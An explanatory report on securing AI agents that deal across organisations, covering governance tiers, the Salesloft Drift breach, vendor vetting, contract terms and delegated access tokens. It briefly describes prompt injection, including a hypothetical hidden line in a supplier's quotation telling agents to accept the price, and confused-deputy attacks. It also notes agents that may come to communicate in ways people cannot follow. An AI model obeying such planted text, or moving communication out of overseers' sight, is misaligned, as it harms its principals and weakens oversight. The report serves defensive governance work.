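# AI agents that cross organisational boundaries: security and governance

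## What changes when agents from different organisations meet

An AI agent is software in which a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue and answer text, works through a task step by step and acts on other systems. Companies and public bodies first used agents on their own documents, code and customer queries. Those agents increasingly meet agents run by software vendors, suppliers, customers, strangers or attackers. Security and governance then depend on practical matters such as whose instructions an agent follows, what it can do with them, who can stop it, and who is responsible for any damage.

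### Agents and the people behind them

A manufacturer might use an agent to reorder parts. The agent's model receives an instruction to keep at least 500 bearings in stock and a description of the tools it can use: the stock database, the suppliers' catalogues and the order form. It writes a first step, such as a query to the database. Ordinary software runs the query and returns the result to the model, which writes the next step. This repeats until the order has been sent or the agent gets stuck.

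Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe this as a loop of planning, acting and observing, and for them the loop is what makes a system an agent. A program that answers a single prompt, or runs a fixed sequence of steps, does not qualify. (The authors work at Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, and wrote the report for the Australian government.)

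An agent's tools determine which systems it can reach, and its permissions determine what it can do in them. With read-only access to the order system, the manufacturer's agent can recommend a purchase, and with a spending limit of $20,000 it can make one up to that amount. The model chooses its steps while it runs, so nobody can list in advance everything the agent might do. Reid and colleagues report that many agents never leave the experimental stage because risk assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot characterise.

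The operator of an agent is the organisation or person that runs it and can change or stop it. The principal is the organisation or person on whose behalf it acts. If a manufacturer builds and runs its own purchasing agent, it is both operator and principal. If it rents the agent from a software company, it is still the principal, but the software company does some or all of the operating. A supplier's sales agent is a counterparty agent to the manufacturer, meaning that someone else runs it and the manufacturer cannot change its instructions or switch it off. When an agent delegates part of its task to another agent, which may in turn delegate to others, authority passes down a delegation chain.

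Agents usually show what they are allowed to do by presenting an access token, a digital credential that lets its holder use a service within a stated scope and time. They can be tricked into misusing that access in two ways. In prompt injection, someone places text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. This works because the model receives instructions and reading material as one stream of text. A supplier's quotation, for example, could contain a line, invisible to a human reader, telling any agent that processes it to accept the price. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate access that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks that access. The manufacturer's stock-counting agent has no right to spend money, but if it sends the purchasing agent a message that reads like an approved order, the purchasing agent may pay. Security engineers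 knew about this problem long before language models, but Reid and colleagues argue that agents are especially prone to it because developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

Two common standards connect agents to tools and to each other. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an agent use tools and data sources without a custom-built link to each. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents find one another and hand over tasks. Google introduced A2A in 2025, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open software projects, now governs it. MCP exposes tools for a model to call, while A2A exposes a whole agent that another can delegate to, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*. An agent that offers its services over A2A publishes an "agent card", a file listing its skills, address and security requirements. *How Far Does the Poison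 Travel?* (2026) describes how another agent then reads the card, checks that it can meet the requirements, sends its request, and gets back the status of the task and the finished outputs.

Neither MCP nor A2A determines who is entitled to do what. *只有MCP和A2A，撑不起10万级AI智能体群* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS, quotes Kevin Paige, a security chief, who compares both standards to a dial tone because they make the call possible but leave open who has the right to place it.

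### How outside agents arrive

Outside agents can reach an organisation by most routes without anyone there deciding to let them in. Vendors add agents to products that staff already use, and the big office-software suites matter most because they put agents in front of non-technical people by default. A supplier or customer may also replace a person with an agent. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), a trade report from July, reported that agents were already negotiating supplier contracts. Agents may now also produce the documents an insurer receives with a claim.

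Agents can also enter an organisation through software. A package can install one on the computer that downloads it, as a tampered release of the coding tool Cline did in 2026. Agents also write tools that other agents adopt. According to research by Stein (2026), cited by Reid and colleagues, the share of MCP servers showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Attackers also send agents to look for weaknesses and break in. The intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, involved one.

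### Three tiers of common governance

Reid and colleagues classify these meetings by the minimum common governance that binds any two of the interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent in the system. Under federated governance, several organisations each run their own agents but accept shared rules and use shared infrastructure. The organisations may negotiate the rules themselves, or a mediator such as a marketplace may set them. In an open environment, no authority governs both sides.

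The report illustrates the federated tier with a flight from Sydney to Singapore. The flight involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, and it is routine because both countries work within one international framework. "Organisation" has a broad meaning here, so two divisions of one company with separate management and diverging interests can also have a federated relationship.

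The manufacturer's purchasing system can pass through all three tiers. At first, the firm runs three agents of its own. One monitors the stock, one places orders, and one checks each order against the budget. At the supplier, people read the emails. The firm can make its agents exchange filled-in forms instead of free text, so that an order with no delivery date is held instead of being sent with a guessed one. It can also test the whole system in a closed environment and shut down all three agents together. Failures still happen, and Reid and colleagues report that *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) traced roughly one in three to miscoordination between agents. But the firm that suffers a failure in its own system also has the means to fix it.

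Next the manufacturer joins an online marketplace where suppliers' agents negotiate under the marketplace's terms. Reid and colleagues describe a case of this sort, in which a buyer authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Some days into the negotiation, the buyer realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit in its own access system. Because the agent checked its authority only once, at the start, it closes the deal above the corrected limit.

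The mistake lies entirely inside the buyer's firm, but the buyer can no longer undo it alone, because the seller has recorded the sale and may already be shipping. In practice, the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. An order to a human seller would also bind the buyer, but if the seller takes a day to confirm, the buyer has time to call and correct it. Two agents can agree and commit before anyone at either firm has looked at the order.

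The marketplace also introduces misunderstandings that neither firm can see from its own side. Each agent may fill in a "deadline" field correctly by its own firm's definition, even though one firm uses the field for the dispatch date and the other for the arrival date.

The manufacturer then lets its agent buy from anyone on the open web. The agent picks a product-comparison tool from a public directory, and the tool finds a cheaper seller that nobody at the firm has heard of. The comparison tool is a hypothetical from Reid and colleagues. If it skews its results or secretly copies the data that passes through it, there is no review board to remove it and nowhere to complain. The seller's excellent record may consist of endorsements from one agent using many names. The manufacturer may also be unable to tell whether an agent or a person is answering.

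Applied to the manufacturer, their analysis gives roughly the following losses.

| What the manufacturer wants to do | Own agents only | Marketplace with agreed terms | Open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the other agent's model and instructions | Yes | Only what the terms oblige its operator to disclose | No |
| Stop the other agent | Yes | Only through its operator or the marketplace | No |
| Trace an error through every step | Yes, in its own logs | Only if both sides keep records that can be joined | Own side only |
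| Test the agents together beforehand | Yes | Only in joint exercises | Only against stand-ins it builds itself |
| Reverse a mistaken commitment | Yes, while it stays inside the firm | Through a cancellation period or dispute process | Only with the seller's cooperation or through the law |
| Establish who is answerable | Yes | Through the marketplace's identity system, if it has one | Only if the other side offers proof it can check |

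The controls that remain in the right-hand column are those an organisation has over its own agent: fewer tools, spending caps, human approval for large orders, and treating anything that comes in as potentially hostile. Reid and colleagues see two workable approaches in this situation. An organisation can restrict its agent to a narrow job, or it can leave the agent wide powers but let it deal only with counterparties that have voluntarily adopted the same standards of identity and conduct. The second approach depends on registries and reputation systems, which they judge largely immature.

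Under the scheme, an organisation enters the federated or open tier by choosing to operate there. This is hard to reconcile with the scheme's warning that a system built for human customers or suppliers may be classified in the wrong tier, because a customer who sends an agent adds an independently governed agent to the system without asking. No firm can force such an agent to declare itself, and the puzzles that websites use to tell people from machines stop fewer and fewer capable agents. The warning is therefore the better guide. To know its tier, a firm has to ask who or what could be using each channel, since the answer may have changed after the firm built it.

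### How far this had gone by 2026

The Gradient Institute report describes deployment in mid-2026, based on consultations with selected industry representatives from online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and startups that supply agents. The acknowledgements thank ten people for advice on industry practice. This is informed testimony about a handful of organisations, so it cannot be used to estimate percentages, and other firms may differ.

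Those consultations showed two main patterns. Inside organisations, agents helped staff with work that a person or program could check, such as code, research and scheduling. In dealings with outsiders, firms used tightly restricted agents for high-volume tasks that required little discretion, such as turning submitted documents into structured data or answering customer queries from a rulebook. Most of the startups the authors knew of also supplied agents of this kind.

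Deliberate coordination among agents was rare even within a single organisation. Firms had several agents but were not connecting them across business functions. The main exception was coding tools that start helper agents to divide up a task. Agents belonging to different staff did interact by accident, through shared documents and calendars.

Automation between firms mostly covered only one side of a deal. Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers on Walmart's behalf, within set limits, and people handle the suppliers' side. HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates for operators including DHL and Ryder, while people still largely negotiate for the carriers. Reid and colleagues therefore treat a negotiation between two firms' agents as a near-term extension of systems that already work. Consumers were moving faster than companies because they had no risk department to consult, and their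 agents had begun to use companies' customer services. Payment firms were preparing for these agents. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a scheme in Australia that lets cardholders authorise an agent to buy for them and lets merchants see that an agent made the purchase.

Vendors describe adoption as more advanced. In *Your agents are leaving the building* (Grannis, 2026), a Google Cloud engineer stated in March 2026 that companies' agents "already collaborate" with those of partners and suppliers. The article gives no count, and Google created A2A and sells agent software, so this is weak evidence against the Australian consultations' findings.

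Agent cards provide a later and broader measure, though an indirect one. In July, Lane's *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (2026) reported that most cards found online did not follow the standard. In August, API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) reported that 65 organisations published a card, ten of which had one that a correctly built client could read. By mid-November, Lane's *X Has A Docs Platform Agent Card. What Reddit And Meta Publish* (2026) reported 934 conforming cards.

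The rise from ten to 934 cannot safely be read as a growth rate, because the August figure counts organisations and the November figure counts cards, and a wider search would raise the total by itself. An undated tally on the APIs.io catalogue, *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, gives different figures, 421 providers with 258 conforming. A card is also weak evidence of a company's intentions. The card for the social network X comes from a documentation platform, so a company can acquire one as a by-product of other software it uses.

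Evidence on how widely A2A is used is mixed. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reports production use within the protocol's first year, whereas Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, found only 5 of 22 AI firms using it in November. Production use also does not always cross a company boundary. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, from August 2026, describes how the data company Eon used A2A to link parts of its own assistant and found that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking.

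None of these figures counts the tasks that one firm's agent handed to another's, which is the number needed to settle the question. They do show that many more organisations could receive such tasks by late 2026. Without better data, the mid-year picture of one-sided automation is still the best available.

### What carries over from governing people

Organisations have always had to coordinate imperfect actors they only partly control, and Reid and colleagues argue that much of what they learned transfers to AI agents. A firm limits each employee's powers to what the job needs, separates duties so that the person who raises a payment cannot also approve it, keeps audit trails, and investigates suppliers before dealing with them. These practices apply to agents with modest changes. One of the engineers in Grannis's article makes the same case by analogy with outsourcing, and would hold an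 agent to service levels and privacy terms like any contractor. Even the failures that arise between partners' agents, such as bad-faith bargaining and tacit price-fixing, have long histories in human markets.

Other practices rely on assumptions about people that don't hold for agents, most clearly about speed. An error can spread through a chain of agents before a person has opened the first alert, and a reviewer who gets too many approval requests starts approving them without proper review. Finance has dealt with this problem for years, and the report's circuit breaker comes from there. It automatically halts activity that passes a threshold. The problem is new to most purchasing and claims departments, which refer doubtful cases to a supervisor.

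Copies are harder to deal with because they share the same mistakes. A clerk who misreads a policy affects only their own work, and a colleague will probably notice, whereas many agents started from one specification will all misread it in the same way at the same time. This also weakens the separation of duties, which otherwise seems to transfer well to agents. If the manufacturer's ordering agent and its budget-checking agent run on the same model, the second may miss the first's errors because it is prone to the same ones.

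Buying a model from a different developer does less to prevent shared errors than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) evaluated more than 350 models and found that when two of them were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A firm may not even know which model another company's agent uses.

Agents' identities can also be short-lived. An agent may exist for a single task, and dismissal or a lawsuit cannot deter it. Where nobody checks, an agent with a bad record can return under a new name. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million registered agents. Reid and colleagues add that agents that communicate with each other a great deal may gradually start to do so in ways that people cannot follow, though there is less evidence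 of this in ordinary business so far than of the other differences.

Reid and colleagues call some of these failures "genuinely new". The summary that accompanies their report, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), says none is entirely new, but that agents make them faster, larger and harder to catch in time. For someone running a purchasing department, the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Rules about who may approve what still work when agents replace people, but safeguards no longer work if they relied on a second person's independent judgment, the time a reply takes, or an employee's fear of losing the job. Deterrence has to work on the agent's operator and principal instead, which is possible only where someone can connect the agent to them.

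## Finding and vetting agents run by vendors

In the scheme of Reid and colleagues, a vendor's agent usually falls in the federated tier, so the customer depends on what the vendor has agreed to do. The customer still controls what access it gives the agent and can revoke it. In August 2025, an attacker stole the tokens used by a chat agent called Drift, and several hundred companies had to find out quickly how much access they had given its vendor.

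### The Salesloft Drift breach

Drift belongs to Salesloft, which makes sales software. Companies put Drift on their websites to answer visitors, and many also connected it to Salesforce, the online system in which they kept sales and support records. The connection used OAuth tokens, a common kind of access token that a customer grants once and the vendor then stores. Salesloft therefore held working credentials to the Salesforce records of every customer that had made the connection.

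The attacker started with Salesloft. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, its page for security notices, the attacker had access to the company's account on GitHub, a code storage service, from March to June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user, and later reached Drift's cloud servers, where they took the customers' tokens. A Google analyst quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* said that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. Nobody has explained publicly how the attacker got into the GitHub account. CyberScoop noted this in September 2025, and the summary Salesloft posted after the investigation ended does not explain it either.

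From 8 to 18 August the attacker used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce systems. In Google's account of the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) judged that the main aim was to collect more credentials. The attacker searched the exported records for passwords and for keys to cloud services. Support records are a good place to find these because customers paste them into tickets when something stops working.

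One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, published a timeline of the attack to the second and traced the first login to 12 August (Cloudflare, 2025). Over the next few days the attacker counted records, studied how the support team handled cases and checked how much data the system would release at once. On 17 August they copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare's staff pieced together what had happened from the remaining logs. They found 104 tokens for Cloudflare's own services in the stolen text and replaced them all, though they saw no sign that anyone had used them.

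It is also unclear how Salesloft noticed the problem. In its first notice, it said only that it had detected a security issue in Drift that day. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. The two companies notified Cloudflare on 23 August, and Cloudflare told its own affected customers on 2 September. Elastic, a software company that also used Drift, never received a notice that it was affected, but its staff checked anyway and found one exposed email account.

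Salesloft at first told customers that the problem affected only those who had connected Drift to Salesforce, but on 28 August Larsen and colleagues reported that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email feature and used them on 9 August to open a very small number of Google email accounts. Google now advised customers to treat every credential stored in or connected to Drift as stolen. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which are long-lived passwords for software, had to revoke those one by one in each service. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September. Salesforce had also cut off Salesloft's main product, in which investigators found only limited reconnaissance, and that connection returned on 7 September, SecurityWeek reported.

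In August, Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed they were among them, according to a later report in The Hacker News (2025). The true number probably lies between these figures, because some of the 700 may have lost nothing and the 22 leave out any affected companies that kept quiet.

The attacker ran ordinary scripts with valid tokens and never had to trick Drift's chat agent, whose language model played no part. Even thorough testing for prompt injection would not have revealed this risk to a customer. The risk depended on how much the tokens gave access to and where they could be used from. Sophos (2025), a security company, used Drift but had never connected it directly to Salesforce, which greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Salesloft also told customers that genuine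 Drift traffic came only from a known set of network addresses. A rule refusing Drift's tokens from any other address would have stopped the logins that Cloudflare recorded.

### Listing the agents that already have access

To respond to the Drift notice, a company first needed to know whether it used Drift and what Drift could access. Companies need to know the same about every other vendor product that holds credentials, including products without an agent, because an update can add one.

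Single sign-on, the system that lets staff log in to many products with one company account, is the obvious place to start looking, but it misses many products. *The Third-Party Agent Problem* (2026), an article in The Hacker News, reports that about 282 of roughly 1,280 third-party products with built-in AI were behind single sign-on. These figures come from a report promoted by Reco, a company that sells tools for finding such agents, and cover the environments studied for that report. They are useful as a warning but not as an estimate for any particular firm. The search has to cover at least five other places.

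The first things to check are the access grants in the applications that hold the most data: the customer database, email and shared documents, the code store and the finance system. Each has a settings page listing the outside products that people have connected. Salesforce's page, Connected Apps OAuth Usage, shows which apps are in use, how many people use each and whether an administrator has installed it. Salesforce's *Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions* advises administrators to install the apps they trust, limit them to approved users and block the rest. Blocking an app immediately ends its open sessions. Since September 2025 Salesforce has blocked uninstalled apps for most users, but people who had already authorised one can generally keep using it. These older grants therefore need the most attention, and they are also the easiest to miss. An app that nobody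 has used recently may not appear on the page, according to Alibaba Cloud's *阿里云上的Salesforce 针对 Connected Apps 使用限制的变更及准备工作*, a guide to the version of Salesforce it hosts.

The next step is to check service accounts, which are accounts for software rather than people. Somebody should be able to name the vendor that uses each account and the employee who requested it. The search should also cover API keys, because they are stored in the settings of individual services and may not appear in any central list. The account list can't show which vendor is acting when two vendors share an account, or when a vendor's product runs under an employee's login and so looks like the employee.

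Browser extensions can read and change the web pages a person views, and some also connect to business systems. For example, Salesloft's Chrome extension can import records from Salesforce. Cloudflare removed it along with the rest of Salesloft's software. Device-management software can list the extensions on company computers but not those on an employee's own laptop.

Of the five sources, only product change notices can warn of an agent before it arrives. In 2026 Salesloft posted notices that it was adding Ada Chatbot and 1Mind as subcontractors for services including Drift. In August the messaging service Slack launched Slack Code, which lets a user call a coding agent into any conversation, and promised that it needed no "additional IT lift". Each major product needs a named person to read its notices. Notices don't show whether anyone has switched a feature on, and they won't reach the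 security team if a department bought the product with a credit card. Invoices, card statements and expense claims are the best way to find those purchases.

The last place to look for agents is the log of a company's web proxy, the gateway through which its computers reach the internet, which can record outgoing connections to known AI services. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) points out that the log does not identify the program that opened a connection, so an approved application and an employee's home-made script look alike if they call the same AI company. It adds that the log misses laptops away from the office, unless they carry a proxy client, and models that run on the laptop itself. Microsoft's discovery tool compares traffic with a catalogue of more than 31,000 applications and cannot find any that are not listed. A bigger gap is that traffic from a vendor's agent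 may never cross the customer's network, as happened when Drift, running on Salesloft's servers, took data from Salesforce's.

Scanning the laptops fills some of these gaps. Canale and Soulis built a free detector for Windows that combines several clues, mainly which AI service a program contacts and whether it also runs commands. They tested it on one workstation against 12 artificial agents and a set of harmless programs, some of which behaved exactly like agents but contacted ordinary services. The detector found every agent in most runs and flagged none of these lookalikes, while two simpler rules based on behaviour alone flagged every lookalike. It detected an agent that worked only now and then in about one scan in three. The test was small, and the detector doesn't help with agents that run entirely in the vendor's cloud, because they leave no trace on a laptop.

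The results go into one inventory. The example below, with an invented vendor, is an entry for a chat agent on the website of the manufacturer from the previous section.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product and purpose | Harbour Chat: answers website visitors and books sales calls |
| Operator | Harbour Software |
| Principal | The manufacturer's sales department |
| Underlying model provider | OpenAI, according to the vendor's subcontractor list; model version not disclosed |
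| Data reached | Customer contacts, sales calendar, all support tickets since 2019 |
| Actions allowed | Read and export all of the above; create contacts; book meetings |
| Credential lifetime | Renewable token with no end date, granted in 2023 |
| Subcontractors | Model provider, cloud host, email delivery service |
| Who can switch it off | The Salesforce administrator or her deputy, by blocking the app; last tried in October |

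The entry already shows a problem, since an agent that books sales calls does not need six or more years of support tickets. The last row records how the manufacturer cuts off the agent's access, because it may not be able to stop the agent itself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found a pause or stop function described for 20. Four agents that can act on their own, including the business products HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n, had no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

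### Deciding which to examine first

Few firms can examine every vendor closely, so they need to rank the agents in their inventory by how much each can reach and whether anyone can undo what it does. Suppose the manufacturer uses two other vendors' agents besides Harbour Chat. One checks and pays suppliers' invoices, up to $5,000 each and $20,000 a day. The other reads stock levels and drafts orders for a buyer to send.

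The drafting agent ranks last because a bad draft only wastes a few minutes of the buyer's time, and stock levels are of little use to a thief. Harbour Chat is more dangerous than the invoice agent, even though the invoice agent spends money. The invoice agent can lose at most $20,000 before the finance team sees the next day's bank statement, and the bank may recover some of it. If someone copies the support tickets, nobody can get them back, and any customer who ever pasted a password into one could be harmed too. Limiting Harbour Chat to read-only access would not prevent this, because the attacker in the Drift case only needed to read.

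The order depends on the settings as much as on the product. Without the daily limit, the invoice agent would come first. If the manufacturer cut Harbour Chat's access to names and calendars, which would take an administrator a few minutes, Harbour Chat would drop below the invoice agent.

### Questions for the vendor

For the agents at the top of the list, the customer needs answers from the vendor, usually through a questionnaire. The best evidence on how vendors answer comes from American local government. The GovAI Coalition, a group of public bodies, asks vendors to complete an "AI FactSheet" of 23 open questions. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on 39 completed sheets and interviews with 19 people who write or read them. Vendors described the purpose of their products well, but 21 of the 39 sheets contained no performance results. Of those 21,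 18 named a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. When vendors did give numbers, they often wrote something like "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", without describing the test.

The interviews help explain why. The Coalition publishes the sheets in a searchable registry, and some vendors treated them as advertising, including one that wanted to "maximize the eyeballs". Vendors also worried about exposing sensitive information to competitors. A customer that asks privately, under a confidentiality agreement, may therefore get fuller answers. Kuehnert and colleagues also found that the sheets worked best as the start of a conversation. For example, one vendor wrote that it dealt with bias through mandatory human review. A buyer learns little from that answer but can follow up by asking who reviews what. The sheets covered AI products of all kinds, so the study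 is only indirect evidence about agents.

Five questions cover most of what a customer needs, and each calls for a document or a demonstration.

*What tests has the agent passed?* The vendor should produce a report on this agent, tested with its tools connected, that describes the attempted attacks, how often they succeeded and what the vendor changed afterwards. Tests of the underlying model are not enough, because much of the risk comes from the agent's tools and permissions. Few developers publish such reports. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight items of safety information on each of 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 items. Business agents had the widest gaps, with 66% of items missing. For 23 of the 30 agents they found no information on testing by outsiders, and only four agents had their own published safety report. Some developers may have run tests they have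 not published, since the study relied on public documents and correspondence with the companies, four of which sent substantive comments. The findings also describe the end of 2025, and products have changed since.

The customer should ask the vendor for a written history of past incidents that gives the dates when the intruder got in, when the vendor noticed and when it told customers. For the Drift breach, those dates are 22 March, 20 August and, in Cloudflare's case, 23 August. A vendor that reports an old breach candidly may be a better choice than one that reports none, because the second may not have been looking for breaches. The customer should also check news reports and the vendor's security page, because the vendor's first account may be wrong, as Salesloft's was about email.

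*If an attacker steals one customer's credentials, what else can they open?* A vendor can start to answer this with a diagram, but better evidence is a penetration test in which hired experts started from one customer's account and tried to break into another's. Salesloft's security page lists annual outside audits, annual penetration tests, cyber insurance and a scheme for reporting flaws, but a buyer couldn't answer the question from that list.

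*Which model does the agent use, and who decides when it changes?* A new model can behave differently with the same instructions. HubSpot Breeze, for example, automatically selects from OpenAI's models. The customer should ask for the record of past changes and the tests the vendor repeats before each change. If the vendor has no tests, the customer can keep 20 or 30 of its own typical requests and run them after every update.

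A demonstration is the best way for a customer to check whether it can see what the agent did. The vendor performs an action in a trial account, and the customer then asks for the log and checks whether it shows the time, the data read, the action and the person or event that triggered it. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 agents either had no usage monitoring or only warned users when they reached a limit.

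### What a certificate covers

Many vendors answer a questionnaire with certificates. The most common, SOC 2, is an auditor's report on a company's general security controls and covers little about how an agent behaves. AIUC-1, a standard written for AI agents, appeared in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures agents, created it. A founder told Fortune (2025) that the standard should give agents a way to signal trust to large buyers, as SOC 2 did for young software firms. As an insurer, the company has a reason to get the risks right, because it pays for mistakes, but it also has a reason to want its standard widely adopted.

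The scheme combines an audit of the vendor's safeguards and governance with quarterly attacks on the agent by testers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lets vendors show the certificate in its public registry, so a buyer can check that it exists. Quarterly testing suits products that change every few weeks better than a yearly audit does, although a vendor can still replace the model the day after a test.

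Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*, the entry for a sales-coaching tool, states that the certificate applies to a specific AI system or product. It does not automatically extend to another agent from the same vendor, and it cannot cover the customer's own choices, such as connecting the agent to years of support tickets. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which is behind the standard, made a similar argument in a letter to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. It recommended a written conclusion for each high-risk deployment, naming the remaining risks, the person accountable and the changes that would require a new assessment. The buyer has to write that conclusion itself. It should also ask for the full audit report and check the product name, the date and any exceptions.

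### Contract terms

A vendor's answers to a questionnaire describe the vendor at the time it wrote them. A contract can require the vendor to keep to those answers, in addition to any duties the law places on suppliers. The terms below give the substance for a lawyer to adapt, and the time periods are suggestions.

1. The vendor gives a named contact 30 days' notice before it adds an agent, gives an existing agent new tools or changes its model. New agent features stay off until the customer turns them on.
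2. The agent may use only the data and actions in an attached list. The vendor keeps the customer's credentials separate from those of other customers and uses them only from agreed network addresses.
3. The vendor reports any suspected theft or misuse of the customer's data or credentials within 24 hours, before it knows the cause if necessary, to a contact who answers at weekends. It then sends daily updates.
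4. The vendor keeps logs of every login, data request and agent action for 12 months and supplies them within two working days.
5. Once a year, and after any incident, the customer or an auditor acting for several customers may examine the vendor's controls and test results.
6. The vendor lists its subcontractors, gives 30 days' notice of new ones and lets the customer object. It holds them to the same terms and reports their incidents as its own.
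7. When the contract ends, the vendor deletes the customer's data and credentials within 30 days, has its subcontractors do the same and confirms it in writing. The customer revokes all access on the last day without waiting for the vendor.

Several of these terms follow from the Drift dates. Almost five months passed between the start of the intrusion and its discovery, so a vendor that kept logs for 90 days would have lost the records of how it began. Notice within 24 hours would have reached Cloudflare on 21 August instead of 23 August. That was too late to prevent the theft, which had ended on 17 August, but the attacker would have had two fewer days to use the 104 tokens. The subcontractor term matters because a customer may be exposed through a supplier's use of the same product. When Sophos asked its subcontractors about Drift, two confirmed that they were unaffected and a third had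 not yet replied when Sophos published its notice. As for the last term, Sophos's subsidiary Secureworks had shut down Drift and all its connections in April 2025, four months before the thefts.

### Customers who cannot negotiate

A firm that pays $50 a month for a chat agent will get the vendor's standard terms, but it can still benefit from rules that a larger company imposes on the vendor. *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps*, a set of requirements from Salesforce, gave makers of partner apps until 11 May 2026 to secure the tokens that renew their apps' access. Each token must now change every time the app uses it, expire after 30 idle days and work only from listed addresses. Vendors must also report incidents to Salesforce immediately, and Salesforce can suspend those that do not comply. All Salesforce customers get this protection without asking, but vendors certify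 their own compliance, and these rules do not require them to report incidents to customers.

A small firm can take the remaining measures without the vendor's agreement. It can give the agent less access, or leave it unconnected to the customer database, as Sophos did. If the vendor publishes the addresses its product logs in from, the firm can block the product's logins from any others. Clari, which now shares a security page with Salesloft, publishes its addresses for this purpose. Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for its outside services every week. That is too often for most small firms, but twice a year is manageable. The firm should also subscribe to the vendor's security notices and ask its own customers not to put passwords in support tickets.

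Small customers can also act together. The GovAI Coalition has more than 600 public-sector members, many of them too small to get a vendor's attention alone. In practice, a vendor that wants to join the coalition or sell to its members has to complete the FactSheet first. Trade associations could require the same, ideally with test results attached, and split the cost of one audit among the members that use the same vendor.

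## Verifying outside agents and limiting their authority

The attacker in the Drift breach logged in to Salesforce with valid tokens. Each token showed that a customer had connected Drift and what Drift could read, but not whether Salesloft was using the token. Any organisation that receives a request from an outside agent has the same problem. It needs to know which software is calling, who operates it, whom it acts for and what it may do now, but a valid login establishes only some of this.

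When the manufacturer's purchasing agent logs in to a supplier's ordering service, the login shows that the caller holds a credential the supplier gave to the manufacturer. If nobody has stolen the credential, the supplier can infer that the manufacturer operates the agent. The supplier can't tell whether the agent runs the same model and instructions as last week, or which employee wants the goods. The credential may list permitted actions, but the employee's authority may have changed since the supplier issued it.

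Most credentials also grant too much access. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), an article from an open-source project that builds identity software for agents, points out that a credential usually belongs to the agent and covers all its work, but the work comes in short, varied tasks. An agent with a broad credential can pass every login check and still have access to far more than its current task requires.

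### One request through three handovers

A buyer at a manufacturer asks the company's AI agent to purchase server hardware for up to $20,000. The agent agrees a price with a supplier's agent. The supplier uses a subcontractor for delivery, and the subcontractor's agent has to book a slot in the manufacturer's delivery calendar. The subcontractor therefore needs to write to one of the manufacturer's systems, even though the two companies have no contract with each other.

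Six fields in an access token can hold most of the information the calendar needs. The issuer is the service that signs the token. The subject is the person whose authority it carries, and the actor is the agent that uses it. The audience is the system that should accept it, the scope is the list of permitted actions, and the expiry is the time it stops working. In a careful set-up, the manufacturer's authorisation server would issue one token for each handover on the day of the sale.

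| | Buyer to purchasing agent | Purchasing agent to supplier's agent | Supplier's agent to subcontractor's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Manufacturer's authorisation server | Manufacturer's authorisation server | Manufacturer's authorisation server |
| Subject | The buyer | The buyer | The buyer |
| Actor | Purchasing agent | Supplier's agent, after the purchasing agent | Subcontractor's agent, after the other two |
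| Audience | Ordering system and delivery calendar | Delivery calendar | Delivery calendar |
| Scope | Order server hardware up to $20,000; view and book deliveries | View free slots; book one delivery for order 4417 | Book one delivery for order 4417 on Thursday morning |
| Expiry | 17:00 | 15:00 | 14:15 |

(The purchasing agent also needs a credential for the supplier's service. The supplier decides which credentials it accepts there, and they are separate from these tokens, which carry the manufacturer's authority outwards.)

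The purchasing agent exchanges its token at the authorisation server for a narrower one that names the supplier's agent as the actor, and never forwards the original. The supplier's agent later does the same for the subcontractor's agent. The OAuth extension for this is called Token Exchange. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the existing remedies for poorly documented delegation because it supports a signed record of the delegation chain. When the subcontractor's agent asks for Thursday at nine, the calendar checks all six fields, and its log can be used to trace the request back to the buyer.

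If the purchasing agent had forwarded its own token, the supplier's agent could have placed further orders in the manufacturer's name, and the log would have recorded the purchasing agent as the caller. The supplier might also have learned the $20,000 limit, which is useful to a seller in a negotiation.

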